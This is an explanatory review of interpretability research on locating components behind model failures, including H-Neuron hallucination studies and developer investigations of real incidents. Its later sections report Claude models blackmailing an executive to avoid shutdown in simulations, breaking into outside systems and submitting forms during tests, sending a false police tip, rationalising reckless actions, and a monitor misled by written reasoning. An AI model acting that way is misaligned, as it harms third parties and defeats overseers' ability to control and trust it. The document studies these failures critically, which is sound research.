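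Classifiers using H-Neurons beat those using random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the H-Neuron classifier did worse than guessing. The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, before fine-tuning, so the link with hallucination probably forms during pretraining.

### What changed when they scaled the neurons

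To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model generated its answers. They predicted that this would affect "over-compliance", their term for satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. They measured four kinds:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
- adopting a false statement that the prompt presents as information
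- giving up a correct answer when the user expresses doubt
- following harmful instructions

All four generally became more common as the factor rose and less common as it fell, and the effect was stronger in the three smaller models. Some curves were uneven. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, increasing amplification first made the model give up more of its correct answers, then fewer.

The researchers concluded that H-Neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it. Their experiment only partly supports this. They did not report a change in wrong answers to factual questions, the failure they used to find the neurons. They also did not describe a control in which they scaled random neurons, and tripling the activity of any influential neurons might weaken a model's learned refusals. The second benchmark is an odd measure of failure, because the prompt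 asks the model to answer from the information provided.

The choice of neurons also depended on the intervention. Gao and colleagues set the strength of the L1 penalty to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. This was meant to protect the model's other abilities, but it favours sets of neurons that look harmless to suppress.

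### The April 2026 test

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the neurons that predict errors in one subject also predict them in another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 1,000 questions from each of six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities. They ran a separate regression for each model and subject.

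The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on new questions from the same subject but only 0.563 on other subjects. A few did much worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on software questions had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons linked to errors in one subject may be linked to right answers in another. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier learned to detect "yes" answers, since both tasks offer two possible answers. If "yes" is usually wrong for software questions and usually right for moral questions, the classifier's ranking would be reversed on the moral questions.

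They then scaled the highest-ranked neurons for each subject in three models, using 200 held-out questions per subject. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), about seven extra errors in 3,600 questions. Tripling their activity lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect at any setting.

The sample was large enough that an average change of even 1 percentage point would be hard to reconcile with the data, since a p-value of 0.316 implies a standard error of about 0.002. Corrections and new errors could still have cancelled out in the average, as they did in Hu and colleagues' first experiment on rewritten questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that H-Neurons are useful markers of hallucination but that this many of them are not enough to control it.

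### The September 2026 test

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, followed the original method more closely. They also asked each question ten times and kept only those the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

Detection worked again, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The researchers say that the first two results exceed the original ones, but they compare two different measures, their AUROC's distance from 0.5 and the original study's advantage in accuracy over random neurons.

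For the causal test, they scaled the selected neurons and counted right answers to 500 held-out questions, repeating each condition with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Neurons | Set to zero | Unmodified | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% |

The difference between the zero and unmodified conditions was statistically significant in both models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm that H-Neurons have a larger causal effect than random neurons in the same layers.

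But if these neurons caused wrong answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy instead. Doubling their activity also lowered it. Both results would be expected if any disturbance of these neurons slightly harms the model. The researchers didn't test the model's other abilities, which they call the most important omission for future work to address.

Alternatively, the model may have become more cautious and refused more often, since the automatic grader counted refusals as wrong. The fall in accuracy would then fit the original claim about compliance, but the study does not report refusals separately.

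It's also uncertain how much more the H-Neurons affect accuracy than random neurons do. The results list a "random baseline" of 0.482 for Gemma and 0.504 for MedGemma, which could be accuracies or p-values. If 0.482 is an accuracy, intervening on random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop caused by intervening on the H-Neurons.

### Representatives of larger groups

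Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons are the only ones that carry the signal. They found 22 H-Neurons across the three sets of questions in Gemma, and 19 of them correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the regression had left out.

The selection changed when the researchers resampled the data, as usually happens when an L1 penalty is applied to correlated neurons. Agreement between two selections, measured as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.45 means sharing about six. When they replaced the L1 penalty with one on squared weights, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original choices still ranked at the top.

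The neuron sets for different question datasets overlapped even less. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so two sets with no neurons in common can evidently carry much of the same information.

Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 was selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. The researchers suggest testing it alone, but it too may be just one representative of a group of neurons.

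### Why the three studies disagree

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models scaled | Six, 4B to 70B | Three, 3B to 8B | Two, both 4B |
| Neurons scaled | 0.001% to 0.035% of the total | Under 0.1%, exact number unclear | 9 and 7 |
| Outcome | Four kinds of compliance | Wrong answers in six subjects | Right answers to factual questions |
| Test questions | Four benchmarks, including 390 harmful requests | 200 per subject | 500 |
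| Random neurons scaled too | Not described | Yes, from anywhere in the network | Yes, from the same layers |
| Effect of setting to zero | Less compliance | No detectable change | Accuracy falls by 0.9 to 2.4 points |

The outcome measure is the most likely explanation. Switching off a few neurons can't supply a fact that the model never learned. At best, it can make the model answer "I don't know" instead of giving a false answer. Five of the six tasks in the April study require the model to choose from fixed options, which leaves little room for that response, and the September study counted it as an error. Neither study could therefore have detected a shift from false answers to "I don't know", which the original claim predicts. A better test would count right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately, and would scale a matched set of random neurons for comparison.

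The neuron sets differ too. The April study used a version of CETT that doesn't divide by the length of the block's output vector, so it may rank different neurons highest. The September study selected 9 neurons for TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B, where the original selected about 35. If many neurons contribute to the effect, scaling fewer of them would change the behaviour less.

The choice of models is a poor explanation, since the original study also tested the Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models used in the April study and the Gemma 3 4B model used in the September study. The April estimate is also too precise for sample size to explain that result. The missing control is a more serious possibility, because part of the original effect could come from the scaling itself. Ruling that out would require repeating the compliance tests with random neurons.

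### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reported a wider gap between detection and control in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They gave Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions, 50 about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The model's activations still separated the two groups perfectly. From layer 5 onwards, a probe on the last token of the question had an AUROC of 1.000, and so did the direction given by the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this direction during generation made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, although the researchers had expected it to refuse more often.

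Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the groups didn't change the model's behaviour. One SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times had no effect except that the model lost two correct answers.

The perfect score may partly reflect how unusual the invented names look. The length of the name's embedding, its vector before the network's first layer, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. The network can therefore encode that a word is unfamiliar without encoding that the country doesn't exist.

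The researchers did find one direction that both detected invented things and reduced made-up answers. They built it from the network's output weights by subtracting the weights for confident opening words such as "The" from those for cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding this direction lowered the share of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

They also measured the cosine between this detection direction and one built from words of refusal. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They found a cosine of 0.12, and between 0.13 and 0.20 in three other models. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports lower cosines, from 0.01 to 0.09, between directions that detect which values a text emphasises and directions that change this emphasis.

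A classifier can detect a failure perfectly even when its direction is far from that of the failure signal. Suppose neuron A's activation is the failure signal plus background noise, and neuron B's activation is the same noise alone. The best classifier is A − B, because the subtraction removes the noise. It gives B as much weight as A, although B has nothing to do with the failure. The cosine between the classifier's direction, (1, −1), and the failure signal's direction, (1, 0), is 0.71. If the noise in A is the sum of 99 independent sources, each measured by its own neuron, the cosine falls to 0.1 while detection remains perfect.

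However, we can't tell from a low cosine whether a direction can steer. Galeone and colleagues found that their two directions for detecting invented things were almost perpendicular to each other (cosine 0.11). They also found that a data-based detector was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction for a behaviour they could steer easily.

### Neurons that respond to literary prose

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation written by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly between the two texts at p < 0.05. Because so many neurons passed this test, we can learn little about any one of them from its result. The two texts differ in vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation, and almost any neuron responds to some of these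 differences.

He then set some of the highest-ranked neurons to zero while the model continued three sentences in the style of the story, and scored the style of the continuations using short words, sentence length and commas. In one layer, zeroing a single neuron lowered the score by 13.4%, but zeroing 50 raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Zeroing neurons in four layers at once lowered it by 20.7%.

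Enkhbayar's amplification results make it hard to believe his suggestion that some of these neurons may hold the model back from writing literary prose. Multiplying the activity of neurons that are more active on Melville's prose by 2.5 also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas. If both removing and amplifying such neurons can make the text more "literary" by these measures, the measures may reflect a general disturbance.

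The evidence is also weak because the study used only three prompts, its score doesn't measure quality, and it describes no ablation of random neurons. Some of its numbers conflict. The largest effect size is 1.4 in the text but 3.12 in a table, and the study reports 156 overlapping passages, although the story's 14,000 words would fill only about 50 of the stated length. The study shows that a neuron's activity as the model reads a text is a poor guide to what the neuron does when the model writes, but it doesn't show that these neurons suppress good style.

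### Latents that respond to particular words

A component can also predict a behaviour because it responds to words that usually accompany the behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for SAE latents that seem to represent reasoning. Earlier studies had found such latents by comparing texts that reason step by step with texts that don't, but step-by-step texts contain more words like "wait" and "therefore".

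For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers selected the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference between texts with and without reasoning. They then took texts without reasoning and inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most strongly. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became active, depending on the combination.

For latents that passed this test, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate them. It also paraphrased reasoning texts to see whether the latents would stop activating. No latent met all the criteria for representing reasoning, but these criteria are strict, since a determined search will probably find counterexamples for almost any latent. The insertion test is stronger evidence because it applies the same simple change to every latent.

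Ma and colleagues also suggest why autoencoders might favour such words. SAE training usually penalises each active latent, and in their model this penalty sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Suppose a text's activation has a part of size 1 for the word "wait", always in the same direction, and another part of size 1 for the reasoning, spread over 100 directions because people can phrase the same argument in many ways. Each of those 100 directions gets only about 0.1. With a threshold of 0.25, the latent for "wait" stays active and almost all the others are set to zero.

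The same confusion could easily arise in a search for failures. If a model writes "wait" more often in wrong solutions, a latent for that word will predict wrong answers. The latent might even affect the answers, since making the model write "wait" could prompt it to check its work, but the latent wouldn't represent the faulty reasoning.

### Four reasons for the gap

| Why the component predicts failure | Effect of switching it off | How to check |
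|---|---|---|
| Something else causes both its activity and the failure | None | Compare failures and successes on the same or closely matched prompts |
| The failure causes its activity | None on that failure | Measure its activity before the failure begins |
| It contributes, but other components do the same job | Little or none | Switch off the whole group |
| It counteracts the failure | More failures | Increase its activity and see whether failures decrease |

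Any of these could explain why the H-Neurons predict hallucination. The questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure people and places than the ones it always gets right. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would then predict hallucination even if it had no effect on the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove this difference, but Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues both discarded the questions that the model got right only some of the time.

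Some H-Neurons may also react to errors the model has already made. The original study measured activity on the answer tokens, and by the second token of a wrong name, the wrong answer is largely determined. A neuron that responds to the mismatch between the question and the name would predict the error very well, but switching it off wouldn't prevent the error. This can't explain the failed control in the "Norlandia" experiment, where the researchers measured activations before the answer began.

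Redundancy is consistent with the correlated groups that Cavus and colleagues found. If 20 neurons contribute equally to a failure and the regression keeps only one, setting that neuron to zero removes only a twentieth of the contribution. Redundancy might also explain why ablating 500 neurons had no effect in Galeone and colleagues' experiment. All 500 were in layer 15, while most of the signal along one of their detection directions builds up in layers 18 to 25.

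A component that counteracts failures is the most misleading kind, because it is most active where failures are common. Suppose a neuron helps the model say "I don't know" and is active only on hard questions. The model fails on 60% of the hard questions and 5% of the easy ones, so the neuron looks like a strong candidate for causing failures. But without it, the model would fail on 70% of the hard questions. CETT can't distinguish such a neuron from a harmful one because it measures the length of a neuron's contribution, not its direction. Ahmad and colleagues' "counterweights", which oppose another component's effect, show that networks contain components that oppose the current answer.

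### When prediction and causation agree

Some components both predict a failure and cause it. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models to list academic references from memory, then checked each author, title, year, venue and identifier against a database and, where necessary, the web. All nine models made many mistakes, especially with author names. The researchers then looked in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for neurons that predict errors in each field, using the same kind of contribution score as the H-Neurons study.

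Amplifying the selected neurons produced more errors and suppressing them produced fewer, though suppression helped more in some fields than in others. Switching off random neurons brought no such improvement. This is better evidence of causation than the original H-Neurons experiment, because the researchers measured the same failure they had used to select the neurons, made it both more and less frequent, and had a control.

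They also handled correlated neurons more carefully, by combining an elastic net with stability selection. An elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to the L1 penalty, so it tends to keep correlated neurons together. Stability selection repeats the regression on random parts of the data and keeps the neurons chosen most often. As in the April study, the signal was specific. Probes trained on one field had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on that field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

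A single direction can also both detect and control a simple choice about output. When Gemma 2 2B produces JSON, it normally wraps it in extra formatting marks. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that detects this habit and, when added, stops it every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. This agreement is not very surprising, because they built the direction from the output weights of the two competing first tokens and added it in the last layers, so it raises the probability of one token over the other almost directly.

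Refusal may work similarly. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi in which a single neuron detects harmful prompts nearly perfectly, and suppressing it is enough to make a model comply with them. The result held in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent could also be used both to detect a failure and to control it, although the researchers had chosen it largely for its effect on the model's behavior.

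Even for hallucination, a probe that detects the failure can sometimes also be used to control it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether something is unknown to the model. In Qwen and Gemma, steering with the probe's direction worked almost as well as steering with the difference between the group averages. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering towards "unknown" made the model decline to answer some questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Steering prevented these errors much more readily when the model was already uncertain than when it was confident.

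## What have developers found when they investigated real failures?

Most of the experiments described so far began with a failure that researchers had chosen, in a model whose internals they could examine. Developers investigating a released model usually begin with complaints and don't know whether the cause is in the training data, the rewards, the weights or the servers. The best-documented cases are OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations of their own models. Both companies have records that outsiders lack, so hardly anyone else can repeat their analyses.

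### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, because a single "goblin" in an answer was harmless and no evaluation score had dropped.

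The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI divided its deployment logs by the personality the user had selected. One option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins.

Suppose 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions in total. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 would contain 100 mentions, or about 0.1 per 100 responses. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

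The Nerdy instructions don't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained the model to follow those instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that encouraged the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

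This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the instructions during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It suspects a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of these mention goblins, and developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. The next model would then learn the word from examples that may have nothing to do with the Nerdy personality.

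A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI counted as further tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex.

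### Was the reward responsible?

The investigation makes four claims, and the evidence for each has a possible alternative explanation.

| Claim | Evidence | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy instructions bring out goblins | 78 times as many mentions per response, and a drop when OpenAI retired the personality | People who choose Nerdy may ask about different subjects |
| The Nerdy reward favours goblins | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | The reward may favour playful answers, which mention goblins more often |
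| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both | Some other change in training raised both |
| Fine-tuning data passed the habit on to GPT-5.5 | Many examples contain the words | The examples may only reflect a habit the model gets elsewhere |

The second claim is more convincing than an ordinary correlation because a reward that consistently gives goblins higher scores will push the model towards goblins during training, unless another reward offsets it. But OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were or how many datasets it checked. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. A reward unrelated to goblins would favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. That is fairly weak evidence if the audit covered several rewards and OpenAI picked this one because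 it stood out. With hundreds of datasets, chance could not plausibly explain the result.

A simple experiment could show whether the reward responds to the word "goblin" itself. OpenAI could take answers that contain the word, replace it with an ordinary one, and score both versions. It could repeat the test with other whimsical words, such as "wizard", as a control. If the scores hardly changed, the reward would depend on the style of the answers, and the goblins would be a by-product.

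The third claim has the weakest support. If the Nerdy reward raised the rate from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy instructions, and the habit spread, the rate without the instructions might rise from 0.01% to 0.04%. But a different reward or new fine-tuning data could produce the same fourfold rise in both rates. The post doesn't report a test that separates these explanations. OpenAI would have to train the model twice from the same checkpoint, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, and compare the answers written without the Nerdy instructions.

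OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if future models stop mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason. The reward very probably contributed to the goblin mentions in Nerdy answers. OpenAI's account of how those mentions spread to other answers is plausible but untested.

OpenAI did all this by comparing words in deployment logs, scores in training logs and examples in the fine-tuning data, without examining any neurons. The investigation doesn't show which components represent the habit, but OpenAI didn't need to know that to remove the reward.

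### Three faults outside the weights

A model can give bad answers because of a fault outside the network, which a search for faulty components would miss. In August 2025, users began to complain about worse answers from Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the software that runs the models, not to the trained weights.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

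The second bug came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

The third bug affected the last step in producing each token. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and separate software picks one at random from the most probable. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, but a fault in the compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The software could therefore miss the best token even when the network had computed the right probabilities.

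A workaround for a related problem had been hiding this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but they had found only one of two causes.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The first bug would have been hard to detect in any overall score because it affected so few requests. Suppose it raised the failure rate on misrouted requests from 10% to 20%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 10.08%, and detecting that would take about 2.2 million outputs from before the bug and as many from after it. If the log recorded which kind of server had answered, about 200 outputs from each kind would be enough.

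Screening internal components could have badly misled a researcher here. If they had run the answers containing stray Thai words back through the model, they would have found latents for Thai text that separated the failures perfectly, but those latents would have been responding to the error rather than causing it. A better first step is to rerun only the prompts, several times, on a server known to work. If the failures disappear, the cause is probably not in the weights.

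The evidence varies by bug and by model. Engineers tested the compiler fault directly with a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. They confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Claude Opus 3, they had only user reports consistent with the bug. They couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem gives no failure rates from before and after the repairs, so we don't know how much of the users' dissatisfaction each bug explains.

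### Blackmail and stories about evil AI

A developer's explanation can also seem more certain in the news than in the research. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, models from many developers sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Opus 4 was monitoring a fictional company's email when it found that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It then wrote him a threatening message. Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

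Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's statement that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account is more careful. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They considered three explanations for the blackmail:

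- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
- It came from pretraining, and the later safety training didn't cover situations of this kind.

They favour the third explanation. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the simulations the model acted on its own with tools. They suggest that in such an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories continue in its pretraining data.

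One experiment changed only the AI's name in a simulation about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was not named Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to the character "Claude", although the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI had that name.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of documents, which combined such stories with texts about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

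This is good evidence that text about AIs can change how a model behaves in the simulations, but much weaker evidence that text about evil AIs caused the original behaviour, because quite different data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as training on a far larger set of examples closely modelled on the simulations. This doesn't mean that a lack of such chats caused the blackmail. The good stories might likewise have reduced it whatever its cause.

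The case against the other two explanations is incomplete. The researchers argue that if later training had caused the misbehaviour, more of that training should have made the models worse, but it made them better. However, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the work, describes one of the additional training runs as a scaled-down process focused on alignment data and another as reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Neither run would reveal much about the side effects of training for capabilities.

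A direct test would be to remove the suspected text, pretrain the model again and check whether it still resorts to blackmail. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, but a small model might be enough if it showed the behaviour at all. Influence functions could at least estimate whether stories about hostile AIs contribute more to the behaviour than other documents do. The experiments behind Anthropic's claim add new text and leave the suspected text in place.

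According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this evaluation, but this doesn't show that the source of the behavior is gone. Training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

### What activations added to the transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The company found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth case in a batch of transcripts that this review had missed.

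For a second assessment, published in September, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for closer reading. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. This result is reassuring, but it depends on the first scan recognising internet access and on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of other Claude models.

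The two reports explain the behaviour differently. In July, the models' written reasoning seemed to show that they had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

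The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly said this about roughly 1% of the evidence. It could evidently recognise the signs, but didn't do so during the task.

The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue, a method similar to the paired prompts used to test failure patterns. At one decision point, adding stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took out-of-bounds actions about 45% of the time, so what it wrote about the target was only weakly related to what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was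 real stopped it from following its original plan.

In another of the incidents, the belief written in an internal research model's reasoning did affect its behaviour. The model backed off every time when the investigators inserted a sentence stating that the situation was real, 14% of the time when the sentence was neutral, and never when it stated that everything was simulated.

Anthropic then examined the activations with the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44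 of these (19%) the description indicated that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text did.

These measurements suggest that the model's written confidence may not have matched its internal state, a mismatch that reading its output could not have revealed. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent things. The assessment also doesn't give the rate at which the tool reports "this is real" when a model is working in a genuine simulation. If that rate is also 19%, the 44 cases are not evidence of a mismatch. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% comes from tokens in a single transcript, which are far from independent.

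For the research model, Anthropic did compare answers where the model continued with answers where it stopped. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it wouldn't act against a real target but carried on with the task anyway. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation in 10 of these, and Anthropic found no reliable signal of it in answers where the model stopped. Anthropic doesn't state how many answers were in that second group. If there were only 15, the number left over from the same question, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no cases about half the time.

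Anthropic does not report changing these internal signals to test whether the behaviour changed. The activations are therefore evidence of what the model may have represented, and the evidence about what caused the behaviour comes from the edited transcripts.

The activations might still be useful for monitoring, because written reasoning can mislead whoever reads the log. Anthropic tested one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%.

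### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training records and found no single cause. Language-model classifiers flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. If the rewards had reinforced this reasoning, we would expect the rate to rise. But an average over all tasks could hide a rise in a few of them, and it's unclear whether the mild forms are related to what happened in the incidents.

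In some training tasks on imitation websites, the intended solution was unavailable, and Mythos 5 excused reckless actions on the grounds that nothing was real. It did so more often than most other recent models. The websites were indeed fake, but this reasoning would be dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from the internet.

The only controlled test was of a possible remedy. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the average score was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training and now calls that a mistake.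 The comparison suggests that their absence contributed to the problem, but it covers only one training run for each version and doesn't show where the habit came from.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks. METR will be able to read transcripts beyond those of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information.

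Another report followed on 9 October 2026. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes less serious cases in which Claude submitted forms it shouldn't have, exploited software flaws or got around restrictions on data. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

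The police confirmed receiving the tip on 18 July and said their system had marked it as spam. They could not confirm why the model sent it. Anthropic's explanation, based on reading the transcript, is that Claude seemed to be producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company says further analysis may change its view. The press accounts mention no measurements of the model's activations.

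## Does a located component explain the failure or help to repair it?

A successful intervention shows that a component contributes to a failure, but not how. For example, the neuron whose removal cut the failures on 400 long prompts from 160 to 107 might draw an attention head away from the instruction at the start of the prompt, or it might push the model towards summarising any long text. Both explanations fit the ablation result, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt should prevent many failures if the neuron diverts the head, and far fewer if it promotes summaries.

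Researchers can't decide between such accounts from a list of components alone, because the list doesn't show what activates the neuron or how its output leads to the wrong answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosopher James Woodward's view that a causal explanation includes claims about what would happen if someone altered the thing explained. Researchers can test such claims. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" can sound convincing and still be wrong about the computation.

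*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, says an explanation should be faithful to the computation, short enough for people to inspect, and valid beyond the examples that produced it. These aims conflict. A very short explanation may leave out components that matter only on rare inputs, which is a serious defect when the failures are rare.

### Rules for when a neuron matters

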